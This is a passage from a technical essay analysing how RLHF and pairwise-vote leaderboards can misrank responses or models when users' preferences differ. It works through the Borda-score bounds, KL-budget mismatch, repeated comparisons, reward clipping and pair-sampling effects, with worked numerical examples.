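We also know that BC(w) ≥ BC(x\*). Putting this together with the two bounds gives

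ℓU(x\*) ≤ U(w)/4 + (1/4 − ℓ)U(μ).

Replace U(μ) with the larger quantity F(β)U(w). Since ℓF(β) = 1/4, the right side becomes F(β)U(w)/4, and dividing by ℓ gives U(x\*) ≤ F(β)²U(w).

The factor appears twice because RLHF compares w and x\* with typical opponents rather than directly with each other, and the curvature of the logistic function can both inflate the score of w and lower the score of x\*.

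Gölz and colleagues also show that RLHF can do strictly worse than F(β) for every β. Here is a version of their example with β = 4.6 and three responses.

| Users | Share | Utility from a | Utility from b | Utility from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love b, like a | 2.3% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| Love a | 1.8% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mildly prefer c | 95.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average | | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

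Suppose 99% of the responses drawn for comparison are b, and a and c make up 0.5% each. Then a and c are almost always compared with b. Response a beats b exactly 50% of the time, and c beats b 50.01% of the time. This gives c the highest Borda score, so RLHF produces c every time, even though a would give users 3.1 times as much utility.

The loss builds up over two near-ties. Response b is about 2.3 times as good as c but narrowly loses to it, for the same reason as in the coin-flip example. Response a is 1.34 times as good as b but only ties with it, because the users who love b also get a lot of value from a, and their choices between the two don't reflect that value.

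Nothing is mismatched in this example. The reference policy can be the same as μ, and a budget of 5.3 is then enough to allow any policy. Unlike the loss in the coin-flip example, this one is partly avoidable. Response a wins 50.7% of its comparisons with c. Unlimited data would reveal this, but only one comparison in 20,000 is between a and c, so these comparisons have almost no effect on the fitted rewards. A method based on head-to-head results would give no reason to choose c.

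Let γ be the difference between what the first group in the table gets from b and from a, which is 0.43 here. When the stakes of the large group shrink to zero, the distortion in this type of example approaches

F(β) · (1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2)).

The expression in brackets is strictly between 1 and 2 for every γ between 0 and 1. With a suitable γ, it approaches 2 as β grows. Since F(β) approaches β/2, the lower bound on RLHF's distortion approaches β. The table uses the best γ for each β.

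| β | Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | F(β), the best guarantee for any method | RLHF's distortion, lower bound | F(β)², upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.35 | 3.15 | 5.51 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

At β = 1, replacing RLHF would gain little, since its guarantee is already close to the best possible. At β = 10, the true worst case could be anywhere from 8 to 25. These bounds alone do not determine whether the worst case grows in proportion to β or to β².

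Gölz and colleagues use the row for β = 4.6 to put their results in perspective. This value comes from the 1% error rate, since log(0.99/0.01) is about 4.6. The best possible method then guarantees users 43% of the achievable average utility, whatever the population. RLHF guarantees them at least 18%, and for some populations it delivers only 32%.

The 1% error rate is an assumption, and the right figure depends on what the ends of the utility scale mean. If 0 means gibberish and 1 means a perfect answer, even a careless rater would choose wrongly far less than 1% of the time. An error rate of 0.1% corresponds to β = 6.9, which raises F(β) to 3.5. If all the responses come from a competent model and 0 means an unhelpful answer, β could be well below 4.6.

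The upper bound F(β)² also assumes that the budget does not bind. If it does bind, the policy may be unable to concentrate on the top response, and RLHF has to divide probability among the others according to the size of their rewards. If μ also differs from the reference policy, the loss can be exponential in β, as the next section explains. For a binding budget with no mismatch, Gölz and colleagues had only the lower bound and left the rest open. Oko and colleagues have since analysed RLHF with clipped rewards in this more general setting.

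### The same bounds apply to leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by vote. A visitor enters a prompt and chooses between answers from two anonymous models, and the site fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. This is the reward-fitting step of RLHF with models in place of responses. Gölz and colleagues point out that the bounds carry over if we treat each pair of visitor and prompt as a user. The top-ranked model may then be less useful on average than a lower-ranked one, by a factor of about β in bad cases and at most F(β)².

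Even the upper bound depends on drawing the two competitors independently. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and adapts its choices as votes come in. If a site draws models in pairs rather than independently, the fitted reward may no longer correspond to the Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some distributions over pairs the distortion is unbounded at any β, but they don't present evidence that any particular ranking is wrong.

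### Asking each user more than once

The impossibility result assumes one comparison per user, but collecting more from each user does not change the bound for RLHF. Gölz and colleagues extend the result to any number of comparisons per user, for all methods that rarely choose a Condorcet loser, a response that loses head to head against every other. RLHF never picks a Condorcet loser if the budget allows any policy, because a Condorcet loser's Borda score is below 1/2 and the highest Borda score is at least 1/2. The proof makes the majority in the coin-flip example care slightly more, so that a becomes a Condorcet loser. The extension is restricted to these methods because a method that tracked which answers came from the same person might identify a as the best response despite its losses.

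The population in which 2.5% love a shows how. Suppose each user compares a with the same other response b several times, choosing at random and independently each time. With two comparisons per user, a wins both for 25.6% of users, and so does b. Identical users with a 50% win rate would give 25%, so the developer can tell that users differ, but not which response the devoted minority loves. With three comparisons, a wins all of them for 13.7% of users and b for 13.1%, which is evidence that the strongest preferences are for a.

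Three comparisons are enough to tell this population from its mirror image, but other populations are harder to tell apart. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how many repetitions a developer needs in general. Let p be a user's probability of picking a over b. The probability of any sequence of d answers is a product of d factors, each equal to p or 1 − p, so it is a polynomial in p of degree at most d. With d answers per user, the developer can therefore learn the population averages of p, p², …, p^d, but nothing else about how p varies across users.

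The user's difference in utility between a and b is (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial in p. For every d, Aiyer and Shao construct two populations with the same averages of p, p², …, p^d, although a is better on average in one and b is better on average in the other. A developer who collects d comparisons from each user would see the same data from both populations. This argument, known as moment matching, explains why no fixed number of comparisons per user, including one, can work for every population.

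The differences that can stay hidden get smaller as d grows. Their size is at least 2r^k/(βk), where r = tanh(β/4) and k is the smallest odd number greater than d. At β = 5, a difference of 0.08 in average utility, in either direction, can go undetected with two comparisons per user, and a difference of 0.006 can go undetected with ten. Because the bound shrinks geometrically, the number of comparisons needed to detect a difference of ε grows only as log(1/ε).

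Reaching this rate takes some care. The natural approach is to estimate each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood, restrict it to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average the estimates. But if a user's true difference is 1, the estimate can be too low and never too high. The resulting bias is of order 1/√d, and averaging over more users does not remove it. Aiyer and Shao prove that this method needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons per user. Their better methods use the identity

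log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ_{k≥1} (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k.

Here p^k is the probability that the user picks a in k comparisons in a row, so the developer can estimate each term directly from the answers. Stopping after d terms leaves an error that shrinks exponentially with d. In one version, the developer asks each user for a random number of comparisons, usually only a few, and gives extra weight to the rare long sequences to make up for the ones cut short. The maximum number of comparisons per user still grows as log(1/ε), but the average stays constant. The number of users has to grow roughly as 1/ε².

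These rates treat β as fixed, but their constants depend heavily on it. For ε = 0.01, 28 comparisons per user satisfy the condition in the proof at β = 1, but satisfying it at β = 4.6 takes about 1,050. The lower bound at β = 4.6 is only 7, so the true requirement may be far below a thousand. With the settings from the paper's experiments, the randomised method needs at most about 5 comparisons per user on average at β = 4.6, though a few users would have to answer many more.

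A more serious difficulty is that the answers have to be independent. A person who sees the same two responses again will probably remember the earlier choice and repeat it. If everyone did this, the second answer would add no information. The lower bound of Gölz and colleagues allows for such correlated answers, but under the methods of Aiyer and Shao they would make preferences look stronger than they are. Those methods also require the developer to know β.

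The methods need repeated votes on the same pair of models for the same task, and existing data contain few of these. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Aiyer and Shao tested their methods on simulated votes, some based on preferences estimated from Arena data for five models and 30 groups of prompts. Simple averaging needed many more repetitions when preferences varied more or the mix of tasks was unfavourable, whereas the other methods were hardly affected. In the fully synthetic test, the randomised method averaged at most 2.24 comparisons per user as the smallest gap between models fell from 0.06 to 0.002. All these simulations used β = 1, where the best method with a single comparison per user already guarantees 92% of the achievable average utility. Repeated comparisons can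 improve utility more at higher values of β, but more of them are needed.

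## How a KL budget turns mismatched comparisons into a large loss

The bound F(β)² holds only if the KL budget lets RLHF produce the response with the highest Borda score. If the reference policy almost never produces that response, a modest budget does not let RLHF produce it either, and RLHF must choose among the others by their fitted rewards. Those rewards can rank the others wrongly when raters mostly saw the response that RLHF cannot produce. Gölz and colleagues prove that the resulting loss can grow exponentially with β. Their paper gives only this rate, so the figures below for particular values of β are new calculations from their construction.

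### Three responses and a tiny minority

Most users in the example assign a utility of 1 to response c, 1/β to response a, and 0 to response b. A small minority, making up 10/(10 + e^β) of the population, values only b. At β = 10, the utilities are as follows.

| Users | Share | Utility from a | Utility from b | Utility from c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
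| Average | | 0.100 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

Response c is by far the best, but a still gives users about 220 times the average utility of b. For general β, this ratio is e^β/(10β).

The response mismatch is that raters see almost nothing but c, while the reference policy produces a and b nearly half the time each and c with a tiny probability ε. The paper describes two ways to fill the comparisons with c. In the proof sketch, μ puts most of its weight on c. In the appendix, μ is uniform, but c comes in at least 4e^β identical copies. The second way is more natural for a language model, because a good answer can be worded in many ways.

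### Why the worse response gets the higher reward

The fitted reward follows Borda scores, and nearly every comparison involving a or b is against c, so their rewards depend mainly on how often each beats c. At β = 10, b beats c in 0.050% of comparisons and a in 0.035%, so b gets the higher reward.

In 10,000 comparisons with c, response b wins about 5 times. About 4.5 of those wins come from the minority, who always pick b, and 0.5 come from mistakes by the majority. Response a wins only about 3.5 times in as many comparisons with c. The minority account for 2.3 of those wins because they find both a and c worthless and choose at random. Mistakes by the majority add only 1.2, even though these users prefer a to b.

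The majority's preference between the two alternatives barely affects their win rates against c, because majority users find c so much better than either. Raising a response's utility from 0 to 0.1 raises a majority user's chance of picking it over c from 0.005% to 0.012%. Raising it from 0 to 1 for a minority user raises the chance from 50% to almost 100%. Per unit of utility, the minority affects the win rate 640 times as much as the majority does. The majority had too much influence in the earlier coin-flip example, but here it has too little because its choices fall in the flat tail of the logistic curve, where the slope shrinks exponentially with β.

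The appendix proves this for every β above about 2.3. Let δ be the minority's share. The chance that b beats c exceeds the chance that a beats c by

δ(σ(β) − 1/2) − (1 − δ)(σ(1 − β) − σ(−β)).

The first term is at least δ/3. In the second term, 1 − δ equals δe^β/10, and the two values of σ differ by at most e^(1−β) because the slope of σ at −t never exceeds e^(−t). The second term is therefore at most (e/10)δ, or about 0.27δ, which is less than the first, so b comes out ahead.

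Comparisons between a and b favour a, which wins 73% of them at β = 10, but the many copies of c make these comparisons too rare to change the order. (The appendix concludes that b's Borda score is higher by at least 1/m, where m is the number of responses. Its constants give only about 0.23/m, but the proof depends only on the difference being positive.) The proof uses more copies than necessary. At β = 10 it uses 88,000, but b already gets the higher reward when c is about 3,100 times as common as either a or b.

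The bound F(β)² does not rule this out, because its proof relies on the chosen response having a Borda score of at least 1/2, which guarantees that the response is not much worse than the average response shown to raters. Response b has a Borda score of about 0.0005, so it can be far worse than what raters saw.

| β | Minority share | Average utility of a divided by that of b | How many times as common as a (or b) c must be |
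|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.0 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 220 | 3,100 |
| 15 | 0.0003% | 21,800 | 460,000 |

The 10 in the minority's share is a convenient constant, and other values can give a worse result. At β = 10, the minority could shrink to about 0.016% of users before b lost its lead, and response a would then be 640 times as good as b.

### What the budget does

Ranking a and b in the wrong order would do no harm if RLHF could produce c, because c has both the highest reward and the highest average utility of the three. The KL budget causes the loss by preventing RLHF from producing c.

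Suppose first that ε is so close to zero that no policy within the KL budget can produce c noticeably often. The reference policy is then effectively an even split between a and b, and a budget of log 2 allows any other split. The best policy moves towards a, while the RLHF policy moves equally far towards b. The results for β = 10 are as follows.

| KL budget | Probability of the favoured response | Average utility, best policy | Average utility, RLHF | Ratio |
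|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 72% | 0.072 | 0.028 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.095 | 0.005 | 18 |
| log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 100% | 0.100 | 0.0005 | 220 |

The untrained reference policy gives users 110 times as much utility as the policy that RLHF or DPO reaches with the full budget.

Most of the absolute loss has occurred by a budget of 0.5, where RLHF's average utility is 0.09 below the best policy's, out of an eventual gap of 0.10. The ratio then grows another twelvefold, to 220, because RLHF's average utility is approaching zero, but users lose only about 0.005 more. This ratio corresponds to a fall in average utility from 0.1 to almost nothing, on a scale where c would have been worth 1.

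### When the budget can reach c

A policy that always produces c has a KL divergence of log(1/ε) from the reference policy. If the budget is at least that large, RLHF chooses this policy, and the ratio in this example is 1. For other populations, the bound F(β)² applies again when the budget allows any policy, so the loss can no longer grow exponentially with β.

The loss shrinks long before the budget is that large. Suppose both policies produce c with probability s. Users get about s from c alone, and choosing a instead of b the rest of the time adds at most 0.1. The ratio is therefore at most about 1 + 0.1/s, which falls to 2 when s reaches 10%. For example, if ε is 10^−80 and β = 10, the ratio is 199 with a budget of log 2, 5 with a budget of 5, and 1.8 with a budget of 20.

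How small ε must be for a large loss depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. When nearly all comparisons are against c, the reward of c is 7.6 higher than that of b, while the reward of b is only 0.35 higher than that of a. A penalty of λ = 0.1 makes b 35 times as likely as a, but it also multiplies the ratio of c's probability to b's by about 10^33 relative to the reference policy. Unless c was more than about 10^33 times rarer than b in the reference policy, RLHF uses much of its KL budget on c instead of on separating b from a.

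With a budget of log 2 and β = 10, the ratio depends on ε as follows.

| Reference probability of c | Ratio |
|---|---|
| 10^−6 | 1.3 |
| 10^−20 | 4.4 |
| 10^−40 | 29 |
| 10^−80 | 199 |
| Tending to 0 | 220 |

If the reference policy produces c even once in a million responses, the loss almost disappears. The proof in the appendix avoids this with a small enough ε, which at β = 10 means below 10^−400,000. This is consistent with Oko and colleagues' result, covered in the next section, that the loss grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the mismatch.

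### How realistic the ingredients are

*The sharpness of choices.* At β = 4.6, where a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, the formula e^β/(10β) gives a ratio of only 2.2. With the smallest minority that still puts b ahead, the ratio is 6.4. RLHF can already lose a factor of 3.15 at this β with no mismatch and no binding budget, so the example roughly doubles that loss. Very large ratios need β near 10, where a user makes the same error once in 22,000 choices. People misread and misclick more often than that, and their mistakes would also add wins for a and b unrelated to utility, making the tiny difference between them harder to detect.

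At β = 10, the ratio exceeds 100 only if the minority falls within a narrow range, between 0.016% and 0.1% of users. Below this range, *a* gets the higher reward and RLHF chooses correctly. Above it, *b* is worth more on average, and with a minority of 1% the ratio is just under 10. If a model answers millions of different prompts, some may well have user populations in this range, but they would not be typical.

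A developer would need about 150,000 comparisons of a with c, and as many of b with c, to tell a win rate of 0.050% from one of 0.035% with reasonable confidence. Because a and b each make up at most 0.03% of the responses shown, the developer would have to collect more than 200 million comparisons for a single prompt. With fewer, chance largely decides which of the two gets the higher reward. If RLHF picked response a in half of cases, users would on average get half of what it offers. A real reward model also learns from comparisons on similar prompts, which might correct the order of a and b or make it wrong for other reasons.

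For the missing response c, the relevant reference probability is the total for all responses about as good as c, because any particular wording of a, b or c can easily have a probability of 10^−80 if it is several hundred words long. The total can be very low if c requires a skill the model lacks, but it is unlikely to be 10^−40 if c is merely a better-organised answer.

The KL budget has to be large enough for the policy to separate a from b but too small for it to reach c. When ε is extremely small, the range of budgets that meet both conditions is wide.

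A loss by a factor in the hundreds is therefore implausible, but smaller losses of the same kind could be fairly common. Suppose a developer trains a small model on comparisons that consist mostly of a much stronger model's answers. The small model cannot produce those answers, so training can only make it favour some weaker answers over others. Almost any weak answer loses to a strong one, so the comparisons contain little information about which weak answer is better, and a small group with unusual tastes can change which one ranks higher. The coffee experiment of Brodkey and colleagues does not test this, because every coffee regularly appeared in the comparisons.

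### Pairs that are not drawn independently

So far the two responses in each comparison have been drawn independently from μ. In practice a developer may choose them as a pair. Gölz and colleagues model this with a distribution over pairs that gives every pair a positive probability. The exponential lower bound still holds, but without the Borda link, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any fixed β, even when the budget allows any policy.

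The proof builds a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before it but gives users less utility on average. Users fall into three equally large groups, and Response 1 gives everyone a utility of 1/3. At each step, the group that got the most from the previous response drops to zero utility. Each of the other two groups gains slightly less than half of what that group lost. Two thirds of users therefore prefer the new response, even though total utility is lower.

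The flattening of the logistic curve makes this possible. The group that loses out has about twice as much at stake as either of the others, but its choices are less than twice as lopsided. If Δ is β times the utility that the losing group gives up, each of the other groups gains

(1/β)(Δ/2 − log(1 + tanh³(Δ/4))).

The logarithm disappears from the total. It is small enough that the new response still wins more than half of its comparisons with the old one. The first four responses at β = 5 are as follows.

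| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| 2 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.488 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.214 | 0 | 0.702 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.505 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

The same step can be repeated indefinitely, and average utility tends to zero. It falls each time, and it cannot converge to a positive value because each reduction would then exceed some fixed positive amount.

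Now suppose that almost all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain. The last response then has only one opponent that matters, its predecessor, and the fitted reward has to reproduce its win rate against that opponent. This win rate is above one half, so the last response gets a higher reward than its predecessor. The second-to-last response has two such opponents. The fit already matches its win rate against the last response, so it must also match its win rate against its own predecessor. The same argument applies down the chain, so every response gets a higher reward than its predecessor. RLHF therefore produces the last response, which can be almost worthless.

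New comparisons between neighbouring responses would not reveal the error, which appears only when distant responses are compared. At β = 5, a reward fitted to neighbouring pairs among the first 14 responses predicts that response 14 would beat response 1 in 71% of comparisons, but it would actually win only 29%.

"Unbounded" means that the loss grows without limit as the chain gets longer, but it grows slowly. At β = 5, response 14 still gives users 43% as much utility as response 1. Average utility falls roughly as one over the square root of the chain's length, so a tenfold loss requires about 220 responses and a hundredfold loss about 22,000.

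Many ways of choosing pairs do not cause this problem. Ranking several outputs at once, as in InstructGPT, produces groups of related comparisons. If the outputs in each set are independent draws from μ, so are the two responses in each pair, and the Borda link still holds with unlimited data. Training in rounds would be more worrying if raters compared each round's responses only with those from the previous round.

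### Leaderboards that choose their own pairings

Leaderboards are the clearest case where pairs are not independent draws. A site with many models and limited votes has good reason to match models of similar strength, because the outcome of an uneven match is nearly certain and adds little information. It can skip uneven matches if preferences are transitive. If model A beats B and B beats C, a Bradley-Terry ranking places A above C even if the two are never compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis of Chatbot Arena, lists transitivity and an unbiased choice of pairs among the assumptions behind the site's ranking, and both fail in the chain.

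Inclusion Arena, a leaderboard that collects votes inside ordinary AI apps, has a design similar to the chain above. By default, the site pairs models whose current ratings lie within a set distance of each other (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025, *Inclusion Arena*). If its models formed such a chain, the fitted ratings would put them in the chain's order. The site would then mostly compare neighbours, and the votes on those pairs would confirm the ratings.

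The site also has a safeguard in its placement matches, a binary search in which a new model first plays the model in the middle of the table. Suppose responses 1 to 13 of the chain were already on the board, in their wrong order, and response 14 arrived. It would first play response 7, which beats it 54% of the time, and if it lost, it would start in the lower half of the table instead of at the top. The number of models also limits the damage. Inclusion Arena had 49 models in 2025, and a chain of that length at β = 5 would leave users worse off by a factor of about 4.5. With independently drawn pairs, the guarantee for any number of models is only slightly weaker, at F(5)² = 6.4.

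Chatbot Arena's extra exposure for some models is a less direct risk. An earlier policy of LMArena, the company that runs the site, gave a new model five times the normal sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, and gave the top ten models three times the normal weight. Such weights need not create a chain. If the site drew both models independently in proportion to their weights, μ would be uneven, but the bound F(β)² would still hold. The risk arises when the choice of opponent depends on the first model, which the site's published method allows. According to *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026), the method adapts the probabilities of whole pairs to favour those expected to reduce uncertainty about the scores.

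The same method can correct this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of sampling that pair. Each vote on a pair that comes up a tenth as often then counts ten times as much, and with enough votes the fit is the same as if all pairs were equally common. This restores the link to Borda scores, with every opponent counting equally. In the four-response example, comparisons between neighbours alone rank the responses 4, 3, 2, 1, from best to worst. With equal weight on all six pairs, the order becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, matching the order of average utility. Response 1 still loses narrowly to response 2, but it beats response 3 in 54% of comparisons and response 4 in 56%.

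The company, now called Arena, says it reweights votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) describes sampling as typically uniform, with increases for new or leading models, and promises that scores stay "unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities. The version in use in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, repeats the promise. The effect of reweighting depends on what the weights correct for. LMArena describes a reweighting feature in its open-source ranking code as a way to treat models with fewer battles fairly. Weights that only evened out battles per model would do little about a chain, because all models except the two at the ends already appear equally often. Weights for each pair, as Haghtalab and colleagues describe, do solve the problem.

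Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, confirm that the choice of pairs matters even with unlimited votes. They too weight votes by dividing by the probability of each pair, and they prove that a site cannot let its random sampling of pairs shrink to zero unless it has a perfect substitute for human votes. No weight can make up for the missing votes if a site never compares distant models, and if it compares them only rarely, those few votes get very large weights, which makes the scores noisy.

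Noise already makes leaderboard rankings uncertain. Sargent and colleagues report that on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the data were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the top model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. With margins this thin, a modest change in how a site chooses or weights pairs could also change the leader. The chain requires thin margins, but we would also see them if the top models were about equally good, in which case putting the wrong one first would make very little difference to users.

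"Unbiased" scores are unbiased only as estimates of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model with equal weight on every pair of models, so the loss can still be as large as F(β)². The weighting also depends on which models are on the leaderboard. If a company enters five near-identical versions of one model, beating that model counts five times.

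## When the loss grows only in proportion to the mismatch

In the three-response example, RLHF could give users 1/220 of the average utility of the best policy, but only because the reference policy almost never produced the response that dominated the comparisons. Oko and colleagues (ICML 2026) show that this dependence on mismatch is general. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and attribute the exponential loss to the gap between μ and π_ref rather than to RLHF itself.

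Their main bound uses B, the upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and π_ref. In a regime of KL regularisation that they describe as representative, distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is tight, so no population has distortion above this order and some populations reach it.

B is a logarithm, so it grows slowly. It is at least 6.9 if a response is a thousand times as common in the comparisons as in the reference policy's output, and at least 13.8 if the response is a million times as common.

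The formula gives only a rate of growth, so βB = 50 does not mean that users lose a factor of 50. It cannot hold at B = 0, because no method can guarantee a distortion below F(β). But B is only an upper bound, so we can set it to 1 even when the two distributions are identical, and the formula then gives order β.

### When raters compare the reference policy's own responses

When μ = π_ref, RLHF has distortion O(β), which is the best possible order. According to Brodkey and colleagues, this theorem applies when β is at least 1, both responses in each pair are independent draws from the reference policy, and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

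The earlier upper bound of F(β)² was consistent with a loss that grows as β², even with a budget that allows any policy. The new result rules out this growth when rewards are clipped and the distributions match.

Even when RLHF is optimal up to a constant, its distortion can be about twice that of the best method. The earlier three-response population with near-ties has no mismatch, but RLHF's distortion on such populations approaches β, while the optimum is about β/2. Clipping extreme rewards would not help there, because the three rewards are almost equal.

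Part of the reason why matching helps fits in a few lines. RLHF multiplies each reference probability by a factor that never decreases as the reward increases, and responses with higher rewards also have higher Borda scores. The trained policy's average Borda score is therefore at least as high as the reference policy's, which is exactly 1/2 when μ = π_ref. Averaging the linearisation lemma over responses from the trained policy π and opponents from μ gives

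0 ≤ β(U(π)/4 − ℓU(π_ref)),

and so U(π) ≥ U(π_ref)/F(β).

At β = 10, the trained policy therefore keeps at least a fifth of the reference policy's average utility. In the mismatched example, it kept less than a hundredth. The argument holds for every budget, with or without clipping, but it compares the trained policy only with the reference policy. The theorem addresses the harder question of how far the trained policy falls short of the best one.

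### Why the logarithm appears

An informal argument gives some intuition for the order βB. Suppose raters mostly saw responses that the reference policy produces with probability e^(−B). Moving a share s of the policy's probability to those responses adds roughly sB to the KL divergence. A KL limit of τ therefore allows a share of about τ/B. With B = 30 and τ = 1, the exact share is about 4%.

These are the responses whose quality the comparisons measure well. By the linearisation lemma, a response that wins at least half its comparisons gives users at least U(μ)/F(β), where U(μ) is the average utility of the responses raters saw. A policy that spends its whole budget on such responses gets at least about

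(τ/B) · U(μ)/F(β).

The policy therefore falls short of U(μ) by a factor of at most F(β)B/τ. For large β this is about βB/(2τ), which has the right form when the budget is around 1. The other responses may be badly ranked, but they can do only limited harm if the policy puts a few percent of its probability on good responses.

This reasoning has two gaps. It compares the trained policy with the average compared response instead of the best policy, and it assumes that RLHF uses its budget on the well-measured responses, an assumption that can fail badly.

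### How this fits with the exponential loss

The simplest reconciliation is that the exponential construction has an enormous B. Let ε again be the reference probability of c, the excellent response that fills the comparisons. Merging the other two responses into one cannot increase the KL divergence, and with only two outcomes the divergence is at least π(c) log(1/ε) − log 2. Every policy within the budget therefore satisfies

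π(c) ≤ (τ + log 2)/log(1/ε).

In their appendix, Gölz and colleagues use a budget of 1 and round the numerator up to 2. This bound falls below e^(−β), making the contribution of c negligible, only if log(1/ε) is at least 2e^β. At β = 10, B is then at least 44,000, and the even smaller ε in their proof puts B above 900,000. When B grows exponentially with β, a bound of order βB permits a loss exponential in β, so the two papers' results are consistent.

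But this is only what the proof requires. RLHF does not necessarily put as much probability on c as the budget allows, so it can lose a great deal at a much smaller B. The table shows the ratio of the best policy's average utility to that of RLHF without clipping in the same example, with c in nearly all comparisons and B growing only as 3β².

| β | B | Ratio, budget 0.5 | Ratio, budget log 2 | Ratio, budget 1 | β × B |
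|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 18 | 220 | 67 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 675 | 20 | 21,800 | 145 | 10,100 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 20 | 2,430,000 | 195 | 24,000 |

With a budget of 1, the ratio stays far below βB. Separating a from b uses at most log 2 of the budget, and RLHF has to use the remaining 0.31 on c, which gives c a probability of about 0.31/B. At β = 20, B would have to be about 15 million for the ratio to reach half its maximum of 2.4 million.

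With a budget of log 2, RLHF uses practically everything on moving from a to b and has nothing left for c. The ratio grows exponentially while B grows only quadratically, so no constant or logarithmic factor can account for the difference. The middle column does not contradict the bound of Oko and colleagues, which is for clipped rewards and a particular regime of regularisation. But it shows that these conditions matter, and that the bound cannot hold for unclipped RLHF at every budget.

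A developer who sets a budget would choose exactly log 2 only by coincidence, but developers usually set a penalty, and a range of penalties leads to almost the same divergence. At β = 20 and B = 1,200, any λ between about 0.015 and 0.024 puts nearly all the probability on b and produces at least half of the full distortion factor of 2.4 million. Above that range, a keeps enough probability to be useful, and below it the policy starts to put probability on c.

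A β of 20 is unrealistic because it implies only about one wrong choice in 500 million comparisons between a perfect and a worthless response. At β = 10, all three ratios in the table are well below βB.

### What clipping changes

Brodkey and colleagues describe clipping as limiting the fitted rewards before the developer optimises the policy. Rewards above an upper limit are lowered to it, and rewards below a lower limit are raised to it. Clipping makes a large difference in the example above.

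The fitted reward is on a log-odds scale, which magnifies differences between win rates near 0% or 100%. At β = 10, the reward gap of 0.35 between b and a is as large as the gap between a response that wins 50% of its comparisons and one that wins 59%. An optimiser that uses only rewards treats both gaps the same, although b and a each win less than 0.1% of their comparisons with c, and a difference between such small win rates is very weak evidence about average utility.

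Suppose the developer sets a reward floor 5 below the reward of c. Both a and b lie below the floor in every row of the table, so they end up with the same reward. RLHF then keeps them equally likely and uses its whole budget to make c more likely. The ratio falls to 2 or less in every cell, including the one where it was 2.4 million, because a keeps half of the probability that isn't on c.

A ceiling has the opposite effect. If the developer caps the reward of c at 1 above that of b, moving probability to c raises the expected reward much less, so RLHF uses more of its budget on b. At β = 10, a budget of log 2 and a reference probability of 10^−20 for c, the ratio rises from 4.4 to almost 220. Clipping is therefore not safe in itself. Flattening reward differences among responses that almost always lose helps here, as long as the gap between them and the responses that win is kept.

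There is a related reason to think the log-odds scale is part of the problem. Suppose μ = π_ref and the developer trains the policy to maximise the Borda score instead of the fitted reward. The trained policy's average Borda score is then at least as high as the best policy's. It is also at least 1/2, because the reference policy is within the budget. The earlier proof of the bound F(β)² needs only these two facts, so the bound holds for every budget in this case. The proof fails for the fitted reward because one policy can have a higher expected reward than another but a lower average Borda score. Clipping removes the most stretched parts of the log-odds scale, which limits how much the rankings by expected reward and by average Borda score can differ.

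When the reference policy can produce only weak responses, the floor may also erase a correct ranking among them. In the example, a perfect ranking of a and b would double average utility compared with no ranking. A developer who suspects that the model cannot produce most of the compared responses would do better to collect comparisons among those it can produce.

### How large B is in practice

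B is large for almost any two different models when it is measured over whole texts. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the tokens' log ratios add up. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* computes the divergence this way, summing the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under each model and taking the difference. If another model wrote a 300-token response and gave each token a probability about 11% higher than the reference policy does, each token adds 0.1 to the log ratio, for a total of 30. The response is then about 10 trillion times as likely under the other model. A 10,000-token reasoning trace with the same average would have a log ratio of 1,000.

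B has to cover the worst response, so it is at least as large as the average log ratio over the compared responses, which is KL(μ ‖ π_ref). With β = 4.6 and B = 30, βB is 138, and a guarantee of that order would be close to useless.

These figures probably overstate the mismatch that matters. Suppose we sort responses into types so that every user is indifferent between responses of the same type. Responses of the same type then have the same Borda score and the same fitted reward, so both the RLHF policy and the best policy keep the reference policy's proportions within each type and change only how likely each type is. We can therefore treat each type as a single response without changing the distortion. The relevant B is the one for types, which is never larger than the one for individual responses.

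The mismatch can be much smaller when it is measured by what users care about instead of by exact wording. For a factual question, users may care only whether the answer is correct. If the model that wrote the compared responses is right 90% of the time and the reference policy is right 30% of the time, correct answers are three times as common in the comparisons as under the reference policy, a log ratio of 1.1. The ratio for any particular wording might still be in the trillions.

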